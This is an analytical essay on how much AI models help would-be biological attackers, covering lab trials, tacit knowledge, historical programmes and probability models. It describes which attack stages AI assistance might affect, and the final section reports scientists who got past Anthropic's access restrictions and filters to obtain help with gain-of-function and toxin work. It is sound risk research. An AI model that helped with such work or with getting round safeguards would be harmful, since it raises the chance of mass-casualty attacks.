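Anthropic gives two reasons for its focus on biological weapons. A virus could spread far beyond the people the attackers first infect, and some of the material barriers have fallen because synthetic DNA has become cheaper and standard laboratory supplies are easier to get.

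The chain shows why the fall in material barriers matters so much for AI. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a model raises the chance of success from 50% to 80% at every stage except acquisition, which it doesn't affect.

| Chance of acquiring the materials | Whole chain without the model | Whole chain with the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.4% | 0.35 percentage points |
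| 80% | 5% | 33% | 28 percentage points |

The model multiplies the chance of success by about 6.6 in both cases, but the absolute increase is 80 times as large when the materials are easy to get. The first row resembles a nuclear weapon, and the second is closer to what people fear about biological weapons. So equally good advice from the same model could be nearly irrelevant to one weapon and very dangerous for another.

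The harm from a chemical weapon depends largely on how much of it the attackers deliver, whereas an epidemic caused by a contagious weapon can keep growing after the attack. A small group might therefore cause enormous harm without anything like an army's production capacity. This also makes a low probability of success harder to accept than for a weapon whose effects stay local.

The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) goes further than most in stating that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. If so, models have moved from answering separate questions towards covering a whole part of the chain. But guidance at every step doesn't make success at every step likely, and engineering a pathogen is only part of an attack. An attacker may not even need to engineer one. The Bulletin of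 the Atomic Scientists' *The biosecurity outlook* (2026) lists easier access to existing biological agents as a concern about AI, alongside the design of new threats.

Bajema and Zarka are more doubtful about the later stages. Living organisms are unpredictable, and AI doesn't solve the practical problems of keeping them alive and effective as a weapon. They add that there is little data on weaponisation because the work has no civilian use. Models are therefore likely to be weakest at this stage. If the chance of success there stays close to 1%, even excellent help with research and planning will make only a small difference to the overall chance.

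They also think that the attention to AI and biology has become excessive and may lead governments to neglect nuclear and chemical risks. They argue that much of the literature covers what attackers could do but not whether they want to do it. This is a fair warning about priorities, especially since documented biological attacks are rare. But language models mainly supply knowledge, and knowledge is a larger part of what a would-be attacker lacks in biology than in the nuclear case, where the difficulty of obtaining the material would stop almost anyone.

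How much larger depends on how much of the missing knowledge is tacit. If most of it is, the biological chain has its own difficult step in the laboratory. The low completion rates in Active Site's laboratory trial suggest that it might have one.

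## Laboratory trials and the question of hands-on skill

Many biologists doubt that a better written plan would get a novice much further, because laboratory work takes skills that no plan can fully describe. If they are right, the large gains in recent paper-based trials are weak evidence of danger. Three groups of researchers have now put beginners in laboratories, some with an AI model and some with only the internet, to see whether the model helped.

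### The case that skill is the barrier

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that a lack of expertise and bad organisation have held weapons makers back more than a lack of materials or instructions. Publishing a method doesn't pass on the ability to use it. People usually acquire that ability by working beside someone who already has it and by failing many times.

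Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, similarly told Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than having the right genetic material and hoping for the best. According to the article, a scientist has to know why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one, which nobody can learn from a textbook alone.

"Tacit knowledge" covers several things, and a model may be able to supply only some of them. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes categories that earlier researchers proposed. Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that experts could write down but usually haven't, such as a baker's habit of using less water on humid days. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as recognising by feel when dough is ready for the oven. Communal tacit knowledge is spread among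 people who work together, as in a restaurant kitchen where no single cook could produce the whole menu.

The objection that models can't replace laboratory experience is weakest for unwritten judgement, since models already outscore virologists on troubleshooting questions. It is stronger for bodily skill and teamwork. A model can describe how a technique should feel, but a beginner will still have to practise it and fail a few times. A lone attacker also has no team, and a model that can give some advice on each role still can't do the work of five people.

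### Weeks of practice or years

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, think that people reassured by the tacit-knowledge barrier have lumped easy skills together with hard ones. They rank the skills by how long each takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn, by SecureBio's estimate |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
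| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a method to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They place the expert judgement that exists only in a scientist's head at the far end. They accept that this judgement is a real barrier for novices, and suspect that much of the literature on tacit knowledge is about it. The basic skills are far more common. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, an international engineering biology contest, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

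These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers, who can usually point out poor technique. An attacker working in secret would have to learn alone. SecureBio estimates that this turns days into weeks for even the simplest manual skills, and it probably slows the harder ones more. The times in the table are also the judgements of experienced scientists, who may have forgotten how long they took to learn.

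The dispute is about which skills an attacker would need to cause harm. Jia and colleagues write that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, and that some expert judgement is hard to acquire but unnecessary for a dangerous result. If they are right, inexperience would delay a determined attacker by weeks or months. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because an argument detailed enough to prove it would also work as instructions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews don't refute it, because a government that wants a reliable weapon in large amounts has to adapt and troubleshoot its methods far more than an attacker who would settle for a crude result.

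Even an attacker with modest aims will run into failures, but the common ones have documented solutions that a model can find and explain. If models do help novices in the lab, much of that help will probably come in the middle of SecureBio's table, where a person has to notice a known problem and fix it.

### Two small pilots

In 2024 Anthropic had eight people attempt basic laboratory tasks, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, with or without Claude. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many had suggested. That reading is fair for basic tasks and supports SecureBio's view. However, the pilot couldn't show much about Claude's effect, because the results without it were already good and left little room for improvement.

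The next pilot took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common, safe three-day procedure with bacteria. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Each person could try twice.

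| Result | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If o1 made no difference, chance alone would give its users at least this large a lead on the first attempt about a quarter of the time. The comparison is also imperfect because an expert offered help to anyone who got stuck, and a lone attacker would not have that help.

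The researchers learned more from watching people work. In preparatory sessions they used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly relied on its text instead. The o1 model seemed to avoid the mistake, but its users complained that its answers were too detailed and slowed them down.

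Romero-Severson and colleagues advise future researchers to choose a task that almost nobody can finish with the internet alone, which leaves room to detect a model's effect. They would also give up on statistical significance and concentrate on how a model changes the way people work. Their observations are a good argument for watching closely, but a developer deciding whether to pay for stronger safeguards also needs to know how large the effect is. A very hard task can also leave hardly any successes to compare if almost nobody finishes with a model either, as happened in the largest trial so far.

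### 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on a trial that Active Site ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people recruited in the Boston area. About four-fifths were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, but half came from biological fields, so many knew some of the theory. Of the 153, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had the internet with all known AI tools blocked.

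Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment, with nobody to ask. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed their samples didn't know which group a sample came from.

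The five tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only low-risk materials. Three of them formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Before the trial began, the organisers publicly registered completion of all three as their main measure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

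| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). The forecast for the core sequence was 12% with the internet alone and 27% with models. Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, reports in an essay for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat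 after seeing the results.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped fund the trial. It would have had little opportunity to bias the result, because the organisers had fixed the main measure in advance and the assessors couldn't tell which group each participant was in.

### What nine completions can settle

Only nine people completed the core sequence. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's 6.6%. The observed ratio of the model group's success rate to the other group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from the model cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters to multiplying them by about two and a half.

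The organisers had planned for much higher success rates. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The trial is more informative about large effects. By a standard method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. The forecasters had expected a gain of 15 points, well outside that range. The models of mid-2025 evidently didn't turn a typical novice into a competent virologist in eight weeks. But the data are also consistent with a gain of two or three points, which would matter a great deal if many people made the attempt.

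After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in people's ability. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to about 2.4.

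These estimates are more useful than the count of nine, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had succeeded. Most of the successes were also in handling liquids and growing cells, the two easier tasks. A benefit on those tasks may not carry over to the harder ones, which most people failed.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because everyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few skilled people can raise their group's share at every step. The model group also finished growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others. That difference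 was statistically significant, but it was one of several the researchers tested.

Active Site points out that the chances of success at each task multiply. Multiplying the rates in the table gives only about 2% for the model group and 1% for the internet group, but both did much better than that, presumably because the same capable people tended to succeed at one task after another. An average novice's chances are therefore a poor guide to those of the best few in a large group, and the trial was far too small to measure how much models help such people.

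The participants' work was easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. They didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the organisers had simplified some of the tasks and separated them from one another. But participants had only eight weeks, couldn't ask anyone for help and weren't allowed to study the tasks at home. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that testing the risk from end to end is very hard, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of parts of it.

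### Easier hands, harder choices

If the objection about hands-on skill is right, novices should struggle most with tasks that people normally learn from a mentor. Growing cells is one of these, because it takes sterile technique and an ability to see whether the cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or an AI model, far more than the researchers had expected. This is the best evidence so far for SecureBio's view that people can pick up basic bench skills in weeks.

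Participants may have learned some of those skills by watching other people. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. An online video can show a movement that is hard to put into words, so the internet baseline already includes some of the hands-on knowledge that critics say a chatbot can't provide.

Assembling DNA went much worse, and was the only task at which the model group did worse than the internet group. The models often recommended the wrong materials, even though the task includes a good deal of planning on a computer, where they should have been useful. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were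 wrong".

The participants seem to have noticed this. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Part of the problem may have been how people used the models. Everyone had four hours of training beforehand, and people with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. But 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, which might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Still, people who used the models more or uploaded more pictures weren't more successful at growing cells. The researchers suspect that people needed more prompting skill than a four-hour course could give them.

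### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a closer look at the DNA task, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks of people in the model group, concentrating on an early choice that participants could make entirely on a computer and had to get right for the bench work to succeed.

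In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the correct ones, but only 12 of those 56 succeeded. This suggested that most people failed because of clumsy or careless work at the bench, but the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several options, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones.

| Stage of the task | People in the model group |
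|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested any materials, 31 tried an unworkable choice in the lab, and 17 made a workable choice but still failed. Of the 29 people who made a workable choice, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original figures implied a success rate of 21% at the same stage.

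Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may partly explain why the trial found so little uplift. This is convincing for the DNA task, since manual skill can't rescue an experiment with the wrong ingredients. But the lab work still wasn't easy. Most people who made a workable choice failed, and we can't tell how many of those who chose wrongly would have failed later anyway.

They also report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better, so a new trial might find more uplift. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better at lab work.

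The reanalysis has other limits. The researchers did it after the trial, on one choice in one task, and picked that choice partly because they expected models to be good at it, so they may have found the place where better models would make the most difference. The core sequence also has other hard steps. Only 18% of the model group succeeded at producing a virus, so even perfect advice on the DNA task couldn't have raised completion of the sequence above 18% unless people had also got better at producing a virus.

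The improvement since 2025 has been in the models' answers. No controlled trial has yet tested whether the 2026 models' better answers help novices get better results in the laboratory. The paper trials give reason for caution, because people using a model often scored well below the model on its own.

### Newer models without a newer trial

Tests of the latest models working alone suggest that they still lack some of the judgement at the top of SecureBio's scale. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) selected 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, hid what the scientists had decided, and asked AI agents to choose the next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next step.

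When given a one-sentence hint, the agents often showed that they had the knowledge they needed. That knowledge is more useful to an expert, who can supply the hint, than to a novice who doesn't know what to mention. The test is small, each agent attempted each task only once, and Reilly and colleagues work for the start-up that designed it. Still, the result agrees with what reviewers found when they tested Mythos 5's strategic judgement.

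Novices may more often need help reading an ordinary result. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw laboratory data. Everyday lab work includes failed experiments and unclear images, which tests built on published figures tend to leave out. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still have weaknesses. Like LabBench, the test evaluates AI agents and doesn't involve novices doing lab work.

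A camera might help with manual skills more than text can. OhmyNews' *천재의 시대는 끝나고 AI 장비의 시대가 온다* (2026), a column on a South Korean news site, describes AI glasses that track the wearer's hands and give a warning before a mistake. According to the column, complete beginners wearing the glasses produced data within a week that a Stanford professor couldn't tell from an experienced researcher's. The professor helped develop the glasses, and the column mentions no control group, so the claim is worth testing but is weak evidence for now. If a proper trial confirmed it, the argument that novices can't learn manual skills from AI would be much weaker.

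No published trial has yet repeated Active Site's experiment with 2026 models. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relies on that 153-person trial when it discusses novices in the laboratory. It contrasts the result with the much larger gains novices have made on computer tasks, and suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is a reasonable summary of the evidence, but the laboratory and computer studies also differed in tasks, participants and time limits.

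Active Site plans to repeat its trial as models and users change. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti considers comparable to a leading biology benchmark. He thinks the shortage of people who can run such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money, since this one took four people more than a year. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps every six months, to check whether companies' quicker tests of each model can be trusted.

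This would work for a closed model, because the company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem. Righetti notes that it wouldn't work for an irreversible release, such as that of an open-weight model.

### Experts at the bench

All three laboratory trials studied people with little or no laboratory experience, and nobody seems to have published one with experts. This is a serious gap because experts already have many of the manual skills that novices have to learn, and they are more likely to notice when a model is wrong. Models also helped experts in several of the paper trials. But experts may need the help less, and improvements in written protocols don't show which effect would be larger in the laboratory.

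In an essay METR published in February 2026, Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and if a team is attempting something new, the organisers have no established procedure to judge its success against. Research that could also help an attacker needs closer oversight. He urges researchers to start piloting such trials straight away.

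## What states have, what non-state actors lack, and who gains most

Amodei's third premise is that states can already make these weapons and most non-state actors can't, so the same advice should make much more difference to a non-state actor. Researchers can measure how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory, but they can't run a controlled trial on a government weapons programme or a terrorist cult, so the evidence about those is mostly historical. Past cases show what each kind of attacker had available, and whether a lack of knowledge, organisation or materials held it back.

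### The Soviet and Iraqi programmes

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme, with laboratories, factories and an open-air test site. The programme continued for about two decades after the country signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Thousands of researchers worked for Biopreparat, the officially civilian organisation that did much of the science. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), most of them assumed their research was basic or defensive because nobody had told them its purpose. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the truth only after being promoted into an inner circle.

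A government can therefore use thousands of skilled people without needing them to be willing to kill. A terrorist group usually has no such cover, so it needs people who are both skilled and willing, and any of them could go to the police.

Iraq's programme was much smaller and quicker. Iraq restarted work in the mid-1980s and had filled crude bombs and missile warheads with biological agents by the 1991 Gulf War. As a government, it had advantages that had little to do with science. It could import equipment under civilian cover, give its scientists steady jobs and test weapons on its own military ranges. But governments can waste such advantages through the bad organisation that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

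Money accounted for less of the difference between states and non-state actors than one might expect. Righetti (2025) collects cost estimates for several programmes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI.

| Programme | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union, biological | $35 billion |
| United States, biological | $700 million |
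| Iraq, biological | $80 million |
| Aum Shinrikyo, all weapons of mass destruction | $60 million |
| South Africa, biological | $30 million |

Aum, a Japanese cult, spent about as much as some governments did, though the comparison is rough because the estimates come from different sources and Aum's figure includes its chemical weapons. Iraq had other things that Aum lacked, such as territory that no police force would search.

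Some governments may still be doing this work. The US State Department (2025) published its annual report on arms-control compliance in April 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025) account of the report, China's military continued biological and toxin research with possible military uses in 2024, and used AI in that work. The Department was also concerned about whether research in Russia, North Korea and Iran complied with the Convention. In 2021 it had concluded that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme.

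These are the judgements of a rival government, and outsiders can't see the intelligence behind them. If they are right, the states most likely to want help from AI already have laboratories and trained staff. China's military uses AI, but that doesn't show how much it gains from it. China also has capable models of its own, so an American company's refusal to help would have only a limited effect.

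### Aum Shinrikyo's failures and its one success

Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of what a well-funded non-state group can do. Righetti cites estimates of its wealth ranging from $500 million to $2 billion. It also had trained scientists, its own buildings and several years to work. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

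Aum's biological programme failed. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult tried several times to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax, but nobody is known to have died from these attempts. The anthrax it released in 1993 was a harmless strain used in vaccines. That attack failed partly because the cult didn't have a dangerous strain, and partly because it lacked the expertise to recognise that the one it had wouldn't work. The man in charge had studied biology at graduate level, but he had never made a weapon and had nobody to learn from.

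The cult's organisation added to its problems. Danzig and colleagues found that its strict hierarchy made projects easy to start and fund, but distorted the cult's judgement of their progress. Scientists have good reason not to tell a leader who claims supernatural powers that his plan has failed.

A current language model might have helped with the missing knowledge by explaining a disappointing result or questioning the choice of strain, if someone had described the problem honestly. It would have helped less with the problems caused by the hierarchy, because models still tend to go along with a user's mistaken plan, and a cult that punishes bad news would be unlikely to ask for criticism.

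Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, and later killed 14 in an attack on the Tokyo subway. The cult knew enough chemistry to make the nerve agent, but it prepared the Tokyo attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid. A better-planned attack could have killed hundreds. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the attackers "didn't figure out where they should be releasing it and how".

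Most company tests focus on producing a pathogen, so they could miss a model that helps mainly with the logistics of an attack. Jasper Götting of SecureBio also thinks specialists understand the operational side less well than production. For a group like Aum, which had already produced its weapon, ordinary planning help might have been the most dangerous kind.

Aum's record also shows that these weapons can be a poor choice. Righetti cites an estimate that al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 in today's money on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Aum spent more than 60 times as much on its weapons programmes and killed far fewer. A sensible terrorist would choose other weapons, but Aum's leaders kept going through years of failure. Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, because most of their attempts fail but an occasional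 one succeeds.

### The anthrax letters

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute, acted alone in preparing and posting the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. If so, the attacker already had almost everything he needed. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from, so some doubt about the case remains.

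If the FBI was right, Ivins's job gave him decades of experience, a suitable laboratory and access to the material. A chatbot would have added little. Better checks on who may handle dangerous pathogens would have been far more useful than a safer model.

Aum wanted to attack but lacked the skill, which fits the mismatch between skill and motive that Amodei describes. Ivins, if he was guilty, was a rare exception. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer points out, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon," Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the magazine.

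### How many attacks to expect

Willingness and skill can go into one simple formula:

expected attacks = number of willing people × share who try × chance of success

Suppose 1,000 people are willing to carry out a biological attack, 1% of them try in a given year, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.01 a year, which is one a century on average. If a model raises the chance of success to 1%, the expected number rises to 0.1 a year, or one a decade, even though 99% of attempts still fail.

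Now suppose five governments have weapons programmes, each has a 0.1% chance of ordering an attack in a given year, and a model raises the chance that an attack works from 90% to 95%. The expected number of successful attacks a year rises from 0.0045 to 0.00475. On these invented figures, the model adds 0.00025 successful attacks a year from states and 0.09 from non-state actors, 360 times as many.

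The model helps the state less, partly because a government that succeeds 90% of the time has little room to improve. The state also has other ways to get the same help. If its scientists lack expertise in some technique, they can hire a specialist, send a student abroad to train, or spend another year on the problem. Someone working alone can't do any of that, so a model may be their only source of advice.

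Each number in the formula is uncertain, and an error in one has the same effect as an equally large error in another. If only one willing person in 10,000 tried, instead of one in 100, the expected number of attacks with the model would be 0.001, a tenth of the original estimate without the model. There is little data for estimating these numbers. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or a lack of interest has kept attacks rare.

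The share who try may also rise with the chance of success, since some people who would never start a hopeless project might start one that looked feasible. If a model doubled the share who try as well as raising the success rate to 1%, the expected number of successes would be 0.2 instead of 0.1. Even a model that wasn't much help could raise the share who try if people believed it would help them.

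The formula counts attacks, not deaths. A government can produce more of a weapon than a lone attacker can, and probably a deadlier one, so its attack could kill many more people. In the example, if a state attack killed 360 times as many people as a non-state attack, the state's gain from the model would matter as much as the non-state actors' gain.

### Deterrence

States are also less of a worry because fear of the consequences discourages them from attacking, even when they have the means. An enemy can strike back at a government's cities, armies and leaders. A government that used a biological weapon against a strong country would risk losing a war, and a contagious disease might spread back and kill its own people.

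Deterrence protects people who can retaliate or whose allies will. Iraq's behaviour fits this account. In the 1980s it used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds, who could do little to retaliate in kind. In 1991 it had chemical and biological weapons ready but didn't use them against the American-led coalition, whose leaders had threatened a devastating response. Historians disagree about how much the threat mattered, since Iraq also had practical reasons for holding back. Rhodesia's government killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s with its chemical and biological programme, according to a history that Righetti cites.

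A lone attacker has no territory that a state could bomb in retaliation. The threat of prison may deter some attackers, but not one who expects to die in the attack. An apocalyptic group can be even harder to deter, because it may want the catastrophe that a government would fear. Aum Shinrikyo's leader, for example, prophesied a world war and taught that his followers would survive it.

Police pressure may still hinder a group that the threat of punishment doesn't deter, because the group has to avoid getting caught before it is ready. Danzig and colleagues found that such pressure badly disrupted Aum's work, even when the police knew little about it. Fear of arrest made the cult destroy materials, interrupt projects and rush its last attack.

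Deterrence also depends on knowing who was responsible. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The FBI took nearly seven years to name its suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters case. A government that thought it could pass off an attack as a natural outbreak, or arrange for someone else to carry it out, would have less reason to fear retaliation.

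In an interview for the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy lists an inherited cultural prohibition and the difficulty of acquiring tacit knowledge among the obstacles to turning biology into a weapon. The prohibition probably restrains officials and private citizens alike. But the people who matter most to the risk are the few it doesn't restrain, and a model that gave them skill would make tacit knowledge less of an obstacle.

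### The case that powerful attackers are the greater danger

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated attackers than novices. A disgruntled virologist with a doctorate and a model is much more likely to succeed than an angry person with only the model. Several trials support this view. Experts gained more than students from GPT-4 on written tasks, and reviewers of Mythos 5 found it more helpful to users who knew more.

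Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few with great power. Their mathematical model breaks an attack into independent steps. An attacker's chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, which stays close to zero for the weak, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the powerful. Power follows a power law, so weak attackers vastly outnumber strong ones. On these assumptions, they conclude that if an attack did happen, the attacker would probably be powerful.

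A simplified example shows why. Suppose 10,000 weak attackers each have a 10% chance of succeeding at every step, 10 powerful attackers each have a 90% chance, and each attacker tries once.

| Number of steps | Expected successes, 10,000 weak attackers | Expected successes, 10 powerful attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

With five steps, a success is about 59 times as likely to come from the powerful attackers, even though the weak attackers outnumber them a thousand to one. With three steps, a success is more likely to come from the weak attackers. Sandberg and Nelson also found in their own model that weaker attackers quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

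Their result therefore supports the sceptics' view of the situation before AI and Amodei's view of the direction of change. A model that takes over whole steps moves the attacker down the table. A model that only gives better advice can have a similar effect. If it raises the chance of success at each of the five steps from 10% to 30% for weak attackers and from 90% to 95% for powerful ones, expected successes rise from 0.1 to about 24 for the weak attackers and from 5.9 to 7.7 for the powerful ones.

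The reversal depends on the model helping with every step. Sandberg and Nelson also found that if the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on an attacker. If the weak attackers in the example stay at 10% for even two of the five steps and rise to 30% at the other three, they average only 2.7 successes, and the powerful attackers remain ahead. In Active Site's trial, models didn't measurably help novices through the hardest laboratory tasks, which suggests that hard steps still limited weak attackers in roughly this way in 2025.

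The example also assumes that everyone tries to attack, so it ignores deterrence. If governments with the means to attack are a thousand times less likely to do so than a committed terrorist, the powerful column shrinks accordingly. But some powerful attackers, including Ivins if he was guilty, aren't governments and aren't easily deterred.

### Five cases from Anthropic's platform

Almost all evidence about who uses AI for worrying biology was private until September 2026, when Anthropic described five cases in its report on the misuse of Claude. Anthropic said it knew of no other company that had published such evidence. In all five cases, the users were working scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and they had got around its restrictions. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and it doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

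The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. The researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit papers from the same research.

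In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. The filters on Anthropic's better models restricted the researcher to two of its weakest ones. Anthropic judged the uplift from help with data analysis and study design to be limited and mostly clerical.

The third researcher used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to write a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. The filter didn't block it, because the stated aim was to make a virus weaker. In the fourth and fifth cases, researchers on state-supported projects used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Both projects had plausible medical purposes, but one researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in progress reports.

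Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes two people who reviewed the report before its release. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, considered the findings real-world evidence that bad actors were secretly trying to use AI to improve their chances of building a harmful pathogen.

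Anthropic's conclusion was more cautious. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether the military institute meant to turn its research into a weapon. The report treats the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want American models for work with both peaceful and harmful uses, not of an imminent threat. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

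Weber's description goes beyond what Anthropic published. Weber may be right about some of these scientists, but nobody outside the company can check. A scientist who hides from an American company may be hiding a weapon, or may just want a tool that the company won't sell in that country. Better records of the conversations might not settle the question either, because researchers can contribute to a weapons programme without knowing it, as with Biopreparat.

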